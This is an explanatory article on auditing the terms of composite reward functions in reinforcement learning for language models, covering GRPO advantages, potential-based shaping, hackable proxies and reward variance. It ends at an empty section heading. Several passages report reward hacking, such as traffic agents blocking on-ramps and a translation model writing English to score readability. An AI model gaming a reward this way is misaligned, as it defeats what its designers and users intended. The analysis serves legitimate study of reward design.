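# Auditing the terms of a reward function: which ones track the intended goal, and what the others do to training

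## What a reward decomposition is and how a policy learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions rather than showing it which ones to take. The system being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. The trainer lets the policy attempt a task and scores each complete attempt, or *rollout*, with a number called the *reward*. An optimisation step, the *update*, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

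When the policy is a language model, its situation is the prompt plus what it has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is a finished answer, including any searches the model ran to produce it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts training on a reward with instruction fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the next token of example texts. Training on a reward works on the whole response and teaches the model both what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

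The *intended objective* is what the designer wants from the trained system, and it is rarely given as a formula. The reward is a stand-in that a computer can evaluate many thousands of times. Lambert describes the reward signal in preference training as a proxy at best. The reward is often a sum of several measurements, such as whether the answer is correct, in the right format, short enough, and safe. Auditing a reward function means examining each measurement separately to decide whether it belongs in the sum.

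### The composite reward

For a prompt $x$ and a rollout $y$, the usual form is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, r_k(x,y).$$

Each $r_k$ is a *reward term*, one separately computed score, and $w_k$ is its *nominal weight*, the term's coefficient in the code. The *reward decomposition* consists of the terms, their weights and the rule that combines them into one number. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sum as common practice when designers care about some goals more than others. *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual page for a training tool in the open-source TRL library, documents the same sum over user-supplied scoring functions.

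Designers split a reward into terms partly because they want several things at once. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) began with two equally weighted terms, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model the team added a third term, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the team kept the term because people found the output more readable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on practical reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward has five terms. The agent earns points for correctness and for answers grounded in the retrieved passages, and loses them for too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

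Another reason to split a reward into terms is to give partial credit. Suppose an agent finds every relevant document in three searches but then gets the final answer wrong. A reward that checks only the answer gives it zero, the same as an agent that gets the answer wrong after irrelevant searches. *$S^3$-R1* (2026), which trains a model on questions that need several searches, instead averages an exact-match score for the answer with the fraction of relevant documents the agent found, so the first agent gets 0.5.

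The third reason to decompose a reward is that when the total stops rising, the total alone does not show which part stalled. Hugging Face's trainer logs the mean and standard deviation of each scoring function separately, which makes the stalled part easy to spot.

A reward decomposition includes the rule for combining the terms, which is not always a plain sum. In *CAS* (2026), another method for search agents, the format score has a scaling factor of 0.2, but its sign depends on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 in valid format and 0.8 in broken format. A wrong answer earns 0.2 for valid format, or 0.1 if it at least produced an answer section. The coefficient alone doesn't show that broken format lowers the reward for correct answers, while valid format raises it for wrong ones.

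The boundaries between terms are also partly a matter of choice. *VideoGym* (2026), a training environment for agents that answer questions about long videos, has an "efficiency cost" that is itself a weighted sum of four measurements, with the largest weight (0.4) on runs that the system had to terminate. It updates the policy using the composite reward but adjusts the training curriculum using correctness alone.

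### A running example

The following case is invented. A company trains a question-answering model that can use a search tool. The company wants correct answers, from acceptable sources, in a form its application can display. Its reward is

$$R = r_{\text{corr}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{conf}} - r_{\text{ban}},$$

where every term is 0 or 1:

- $r_{\text{corr}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer.
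- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the application's parser can read the output.
- $r_{\text{conf}}$ is 1 if the model has put a number, any number, in a field labelled "confidence". The team once planned to show this number to users and never did. No person and no program reads it.
- $r_{\text{ban}}$ is 1 if the answer cites a source on a banned list. This almost never happens.

### From reward to advantage

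Is a reward of 1.1 good? That depends on what the policy usually gets on that prompt. If it usually gets 1.2, the trainer should make this rollout slightly less likely. The *advantage* is the reward minus a baseline of this kind, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the update for one prompt step by step. Leaving aside some safeguards on step size, the gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$) comes out as

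$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to rollout $y_i$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this rollout more likely. A positive advantage $A_i$ moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action reduces noise in the updates without changing their average, because probabilities must add up to one, so a push of equal strength on every possible output has no net effect.

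The remaining problem is where to get the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples several rollouts on the same prompt and uses their average. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

This is *group normalisation*. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so that a group with identical rewards yields zeros instead of a division by zero. Group sizes vary in practice. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

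Suppose the invented model answers one question four times, few enough to work through by hand. Every answer parses and none cites a banned source.

| Rollout | Correct | Format | Confidence filled in | Banned source | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.55 | +1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
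| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.55 | −1.09 |

The mean reward is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. The squared deviations are 0.3025, 0.2025, 0.2025 and 0.3025. Their average is 0.2525, so the standard deviation is about 0.5025. Dividing each deviation by 0.5025 gives the last column.

The update makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely, as the company wanted. The format term has no effect on the advantages because all four rollouts earned the same 0.1, which the subtraction removed. The banned-source penalty also drops out. The confidence field still has an effect. Rollouts 1 and 2 differ only in whether the model filled it in, which explains the whole gap of about 0.20 between their advantages. This effect is small compared with that of correctness, which supplies nearly all of the variance in this group. The fraction of the variance that a term supplies is its *advantage share*.

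Implementations differ in two details of the formula, which complicates comparing numbers across papers. The calculation above divides the sum of squares by $G$ to get the standard deviation. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead, which would give advantages of ±0.95 and ±0.78 here. Liu and colleagues must be using $G-1$, because their two-rollout example with rewards 0 and 1 yields ±0.7071, where dividing by $G$ would yield ±1. Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. Hugging Face offers this as a setting and warns that the size of the update then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards.

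### Methods with a critic

Before GRPO, the standard method for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which gets its baseline from a second network. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the policy the *actor* and the second network the *critic*. The critic estimates the reward still to come from the current point, and the advantage measures how much better an action is than that estimate. Tokens in one answer can therefore have different advantages under PPO, whereas GRPO with a single reward at the end gives them all the same one. Mishra and colleagues stress that the decisive reasoning step and the filler around it then get identical credit. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and its estimates are hard to get right because a model that reasons at length may later revise what it has written. When DeepSeek-AI compared the methods on a mathematics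 benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly caught up after tuning. For an audit, the main difference is how the methods treat a term that has the same value in every rollout on a prompt. GRPO removes it exactly, whereas PPO removes it only as far as the critic has learned to predict it.

The training method can change what counts as a reward term. Trainers commonly penalise a policy for drifting too far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. *DeepSeekMath* explains that PPO users normally subtract this penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO puts it in the loss function instead. A list of terms copied from the reward code would therefore usually include the penalty under PPO but omit it under GRPO. DeepSeek-AI suspects that subtracting the penalty from the reward also implicitly penalises long answers, because the penalty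 accumulates token by token.

### Splitting by kind, and splitting over time

A method that predicts future reward can also predict it separately for each term. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) traces this idea to work from 2003 and 2017 that split rewards to speed up learning, not to audit them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains that splitting might help because each component typically depends on only a few features of the situation, so it is easier to predict than the total.

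Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward by type to explain an agent's choices. Their agents learn a *Q-value* for each action, the total reward to expect after taking it, broken into one Q-value per type of reward. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, the researchers subtract the two actions' Q-values for each type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going north beats going east by 6 points on treasure and 3 on gold but loses by 7 on the risk of falling off a cliff. The agent goes north because the gains total 9 and the loss is only 7. When there are many types, the researchers shorten the explanation to the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. In this example, the set includes both gains because 6 alone is less than 7.

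The explanation is only as good as the component values, which are easy to get wrong. The 2017 method learned each component's values as though the agent would pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw an agent trained this way stand directly below a treasure and walk into a wall until the episode ended. The gold value was learned as if the agent would collect gold next, and the treasure value as if it would go for the treasure, so the sum counted both. Their own version finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that this converges to the correct component values when the values are stored in a table. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation, and it is also used for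 debugging.

GRPO learns no Q-values, so there is no such forecast to decompose. That leaves only each term's score on each finished rollout, which the table above shows.

The decompositions described so far split a reward by *kind of goal*. A reward can also be split *over time*, by scoring each step of a rollout, and Juozapaitis and colleagues call the two ideas "orthogonal and complementary". *DeepSeekMath* splits a reward over time and calls this process supervision. A reward model scores every reasoning step, the trainer normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that end at or after it. Early and late tokens then get different advantages, even though the reward covers only one kind of goal.

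Splitting a reward by kind is easy to confuse with splitting it by step when a term measures something that happens along the way. The document score in *$S^3$-R1* rewards good searching, which happens step by step, but the formula adds up the documents from all search turns and puts the result into one total for the rollout, so the reward is still split by kind. Every term in the invented example also applies to the finished rollout. A designer could split the reward both ways by scoring each term at each step, and an audit would then have a grid of numbers to examine instead of a list.

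### The audit question

For each term on the list, the auditor asks what it measures, when it varies, who uses the result, and whether raising it serves the intended objective.

The question has several parts because a term can satisfy one and fail another. The confidence term varies within the group of four above, so it affects what the model learns, but it measures only whether a number is present, and no one uses that number. The company cares a good deal about what its product cites, but the banned-source penalty has the same value in almost every rollout, so it has little effect on what the model learns. The parser relies on the format, and the format term varies on some prompts and not on others. The question applies even to the correctness term, because the code measures agreement with a reference answer, which can be wrong.

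## What it means for a term to track the objective

A reward term *tracks* the intended objective if raising it, with the other terms in place, tends to raise the objective on outputs the policy produces. Three simpler definitions are easier to check, but each misclassifies terms in situations that easily arise during training. The numerical examples below are invented, and most of them use the question-answering company from the running example.

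### Four candidate definitions

A term tracks the objective if it correlates with people's judgements of the model's own outputs, because only those outputs enter the update. The correlation in a fixed dataset of already judged outputs can differ. Suppose a company is thinking of rewarding citations. In its archive of 100 human-written answers, 40 of the 50 that cite a source are correct, compared with 20 of the 50 that don't, a correlation of about 0.41. The model, however, tends to add a citation when its search has found nothing useful. Among 100 of its own answers, 20 of the 50 with a citation are correct, compared with 30 of the 50 without, a correlation of −0.2. The new term would therefore favour answers that are more often wrong.

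Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a gap of this kind in reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. The one trained only on the dataset was the most accurate of the five at ranking pairs from the dataset (76% correct) but the least accurate on pairs from the policy (59%).

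Under another definition, a term tracks the objective if it ranks outputs in the order the designer would. Suppose a question has three possible answers: a fabricated one worth 0 to the company, a brief and solid one worth 9, and a complete one worth 10. A term that scores them 0, 1 and 10 ranks them correctly. A policy that always writes the brief answer averages 9 on the objective and 1 on the term. A policy that writes the fabricated answer half the time and the complete one the other half averages 5 on both, so training on the term favours this second policy. This happens because training raises the average score, and two scores that rank single outputs identically can rank averages differently. The definition also rejects terms the company needs, such as the format term, which scores a readable wrong answer above an unreadable correct one because it is meant to cover only one aspect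 of the answer.

Computing the correlation on the policy's own outputs would reveal the citation problem, but not the problem with the confidence field. Suppose the model answers one question 100 times and fills in the field 50 times. It gets 40 of those 50 answers right, but only 10 of the other 50, so the correlation between filling in the field and being correct is 0.6. But the model can fill in the field without changing its answer. After training, it fills in the field all 100 times, and accuracy ends up where it would have been without the term.

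The definition at the top of this section avoids these mistakes because it concerns what happens when someone pushes on the term. To make it measurable, let $\pi_w$ be the policy that training produces from weights $w$, let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average on the objective, and let $J_k(\pi)$ be its average score on term $k$. Increase the weight of term $k$, leave everything else alone, and retrain to get $\pi_{w'}$. If the term's score went up, the term tracks the objective over that range of weights when

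$$\frac{J(\pi_{w'}) - J(\pi_w)}{J_k(\pi_{w'}) - J_k(\pi_w)} > 0.$$

The numerator is zero for the confidence field. The other terms have to stay in place because they change the answer. A length penalty on its own would teach the model to write nothing, but alongside a correctness term it may only trim padding. A new term can also do harm by weakening an existing one, as OpenAI reported about a user-feedback signal in its 2025 update of GPT-4o.

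This definition can mislead outside the range of weights tested. Suppose a length penalty with weight 0.1 cuts the average answer from 900 tokens to 700 and raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, but at weight 0.3 the average answer has 300 tokens and accuracy is 60%. An auditor who measured only the first step would approve the term, and accuracy would fall 12 points if a colleague then tripled the weight. Measuring the slope also takes two training runs. It still seems the right definition, because an auditor has to decide whether to keep, drop or reweight a term, and only this one of the four measures the result of doing so. Auditors can also easily guard against its error by stating the range of weights they tested. The definitions that take less work to apply are useful for choosing which terms to test this way.

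### Should every term measure part of the goal?

A tempting rule is that every term should measure part of the goal, so a term that doesn't should go. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The reward should resemble the intended objective as closely as possible, because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward.
2. A term that measures no part of the objective rewards something else.
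3. Rewarding something else changes which policy comes out best.
4. The shorter reward that remains after a cut ranks policies at least as well as the longer one did.

The argument for cutting the term works for the confidence field, which rewards a habit nobody wants and can tip a close decision between two answers. Its premise that the term rewards something else is true almost by definition. The other three premises are not always true, and the exceptions matter in practice.

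### Shaping terms

*Shaping* means guiding learning by adding rewards for things the designer doesn't want for their own sake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. FF (2021), in a set of personal notes titled *Reward Shaping*, describes what can go wrong in such a task. The designers rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it could earn more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

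Suppose the goal is 50 metres away, and the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer and 100 points for arriving. Riding straight there earns 150 points. A lap that goes 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points, so the agent earns more by riding sixteen laps, and it can keep riding them forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

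$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it. Here $a$ is the action, which has no influence on $F$ except through where it leads, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps the extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

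The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero as $T$ grows. In an attempt that ends, that term is zero if the final state has potential zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. In the bicycle example it is 50 points, both for the agent that rides straight to the goal and for the one that circles forever, so their returns differ only because the first agent earns the 100 points for arriving.

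The best policy therefore stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by identifying every change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

A term that measures no part of the goal can still leave the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping terms makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. The terms therefore give the agent a head start, which can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot, although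 the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale and so easier to tune.

This exception covers few of the terms in language-model rewards. The document score in *$S^3$-R1* also guides learning, but it stays in the final total instead of cancelling, so a wrong answer with every relevant document scores 0.5, the same as a correct answer with none. A potential-based term would have no effect under GRPO with one total per rollout, because it would add the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every rollout on a prompt, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. It could help only where the trainer gives credit to individual steps.

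### Hackable pairs and simplification

The rule about cutting terms is easy to stretch. If a term measures only a small part of the goal, why not cut that too and keep the reward simple? Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is safe. Take two reward functions, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the totals a policy can expect from each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

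$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there are no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*, and an improvement on one reward never makes the other worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 against 0, when the owner would score them 1 against 2. Coarse weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each at 1 is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner would get 2.5 from the first and 3 from the second.

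*Simplification* is a stricter relation than unhackability. One reward simplifies another if it turns some strict preferences between policies into ties, reverses none, and keeps every existing tie. The equal weights simplify the weights 1, 1.5 and 2. Leaving out the kitchen does not simplify the owner's reward of 1 for each room, even though the pair is unhackable, because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

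These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists which is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But a useful simplification may still not exist. In a toy environment with two states and two actions, any reward that gives three of the four deterministic policies the same value is constant.

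When policies can randomise freely, two non-constant rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically. The proxy that omits the kitchen does not meet this condition. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, while a robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the owner's. The result still holds if the set contains only policies that come close to the best proxy score, so it doesn't depend on including very bad policies.

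A language model is a randomised policy, so an auditor can't assume that a small term is safe to drop. Unless dropping it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, some change in policy that raises the shorter reward will lower the longer one. Suppose the company drops its banned-source penalty. On correctness and the penalty together, a policy with 80% accuracy and no banned citations scored 0.80, and one with 81% accuracy and banned citations in 5% of answers scored 0.76. Without the penalty, the second policy scores higher. The theorem doesn't imply that the company should keep every term, because the longer reward is also a proxy and almost certainly hackable with respect to what the company really wants.

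It is less clear how much this should worry a designer. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking in any particular run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict, and for one of its guarantees it considers only two policies, the best policy for the proxy and a reference policy.

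### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a reference policy into the definition itself. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it fits the objective on some familiar range of behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0,$$

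where the average runs over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and $\tilde m, m$ and $\tilde\sigma, \sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two rewards there. The proxy is hackable in their sense if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with the true reward under normal driving. When trained on speed alone, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The same kind of failure occurred in three other realistic settings, including a language model trained on a small reward model and evaluated with a larger one. The table gives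 the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy in all of these settings, so a check on the starting policy's outputs would have passed every proxy.

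Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how fast the assurance wears off. Measure the gain in each reward over the reference policy in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the reference. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement. The penalty in the table's last column keeps this divergence small. Because the bound applies to a complete reward, an auditor judging a single term also needs to know what the other terms do.

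### An accurate reward can teach slowly

The reward that most closely resembles the objective is not always the best one for training, because a reward also has to give the policy a signal it can learn from. Razin and colleagues separate two properties. *Accuracy* is the share of output pairs that the reward ranks correctly. *Reward variance* is the variance of its scores over the outputs that the current policy writes for a prompt. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write three outputs worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is perfectly accurate on them, but its variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the true values.

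They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy or the true one, is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

In the example, the minimum time rises about 14-fold. The constant factor in that minimum depends on the size of the reward increase, the KL penalty, the output length and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. For a simpler kind of policy, with a separate parameter for each whole output, training with a perfectly accurate reward can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. For these policies, which of two rewards leads to faster training can also provably depend on the starting policy.

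The experiments used sampled gradients on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong reward model served as the true reward. Compressing its scores without changing their ranking cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on the compressed scores, which still ranked every pair correctly, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's pairs correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of these less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, this advantage faded and the true reward could start to fall.

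Across the rewards that Razin and colleagues tried, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28, though the deliberately compressed reward contributes to that figure. They caution that the relationship depends on which rewards are compared. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would restore the spread of a compressed reward used alone. It doesn't do this for a compressed term within a sum, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total.

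### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and ask what each wrong score does to learning. Their theory covers a single prompt, a simple softmax policy and exact gradients. In the cleanest case, where no two outputs share features, the policy's preference for an output $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

its probability times its advantage over the current average reward $\bar r$. An error is usually *benign* if the wrong score lies below the starting average, since the output won't gain probability anyway, or if the policy almost never writes that output. The exception is an excellent output with a score that low, because the policy then has no reason to learn it.

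An error in the reward can be *beneficial* when a mediocre output is much more likely than the best one. Shang and colleagues use true rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. If the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69, the average reward is −0.44. The best output's probability then grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output, where learning nearly stops because there is little variation left to learn from. If the mediocre output is wrongly scored at −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre output starts to lose probability, and the best output's probability grows at about 0.02.

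This error can provably save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that every other output scores below the starting average and that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning the first may not block learning the second. The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even without reward hacking, because a middling score for a bad but common output can keep the policy there for a long time.

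An experiment by Shang and colleagues complicates the case for partial credit. They used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints per prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

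It has been harder to turn the theory into a test that designers can run before training. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors that should be harmless, then used it to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. The adjusted measure usually predicted better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In some of their constraint experiments, the starting rates were far apart, yet the model still learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

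## How much each term moves the policy

A term's nominal weight sets how much it can add to the reward, but not how much it changes the policy, because the policy learns from advantages, which group normalisation computes by rescaling the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. After GRPO training, the readability of one model's translations rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred them to the untrained model's translations only 35.6% of the time. In one sample, the model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

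Ichihara and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. They plot a training run for another model whose translations also became more readable but less accurate. In that run, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores between translations of the same text. A short calculation shows how a term's variation within such a group determines its influence.

### The advantage as a sum over terms

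The derivation below is original here, but it only rearranges the formulas for the reward and the advantage. Take a group of $G$ rollouts on one prompt, and let $r_{k,i}$ be the score of rollout $i$ on term $k$. The reward is a weighted sum, so the group's mean reward is the same weighted sum of the terms' means:

$$\bar R = \sum_k w_k \bar r_k.$$

Subtracting this from the reward of rollout $i$ gives

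$$R_i - \bar R = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k).$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward, $\sigma_R$, gives the advantage:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_R}\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k).$$

Each term adds its own piece to the advantage, with coefficient $w_k/\sigma_R$ rather than $w_k$. The divisor $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward within a group, so it depends on all the terms and changes from prompt to prompt. A weight of 0.1 becomes an effective weight of 0.2 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and of 2 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.05.

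To compare the terms within a group, start from the variance of the total reward. A variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, and covariance can be split over a sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k,\; R\Big) = \sum_k w_k \operatorname{Cov}(r_k, R).$$

Dividing both sides by $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ leaves 1 on the left and one fraction for each term on the right. That fraction is the term's advantage share:

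$$s_k = \frac{w_k \operatorname{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}, \qquad \sum_k s_k = 1.$$

The shares sum to one in every group whose total reward varies. They are the same whether the software divides by $G$ or by $G-1$, because the divisor cancels. The derivation does not require the terms to be independent. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proves the closely related fact that, in every finite group, the variance of the total exactly equals the sum of all the covariances between terms.

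Ichihara and colleagues use a similar measure, the correlation between a term and the advantage. When the terms are uncorrelated, this correlation equals the term's standard deviation divided by the total reward's, and its square is the advantage share. In one of their simulations, two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, and their shares are about 4% and 96%. One benefit of using shares is that they add up to 100%.

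A term's share can be negative. Suppose a group has four right answers that all lack the required format and four wrong answers that all have it. With a format weight of 0.1, the correctness term's share is 111% and the format term's is −11%. The format share is negative because the update makes well-formatted answers less likely.

An auditor also can't use the share to predict what would happen without the term. If the four right answers have the format and the four wrong ones don't, the format term has a share of 9%, but deleting it would leave every advantage at +1 or −1. The share describes where the advantages in a given group come from, and an auditor can't learn more than that from the logged scores.

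### The same bonus in two groups

In the question-answering company's reward, correctness has weight 1 and format has weight 0.1. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, leaving the confidence field empty and citing no banned source. Four answers are right and four are wrong, and two of the right answers and two of the wrong ones parse. On another question, all eight answers are wrong and four of them parse.

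| Group | Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 2 right, format valid | 1.1 | +0.55 | +1.09 |
| | 2 right, format broken | 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| | 2 wrong, format valid | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| | 2 wrong, format broken | 0.0 | −0.55 | −1.09 |
| All eight wrong | 4 with valid format | 0.1 | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| | 4 with broken format | 0.0 | −0.05 | −1.00 |

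In the mixed group, correctness contributes a variance of 0.25 and format contributes 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The format term's share of the total is 0.0025 / 0.2525, or about 1%, which is probably what the designer intended.

When all eight answers are wrong, correctness has no variance, so the format term's share is 100%. The standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, and dividing by it makes the advantages as large as they were in the mixed group. The format term's weight of 0.1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a weight of 0.001 or 10 would produce the same advantages of ±1.

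### When many prompts are tied

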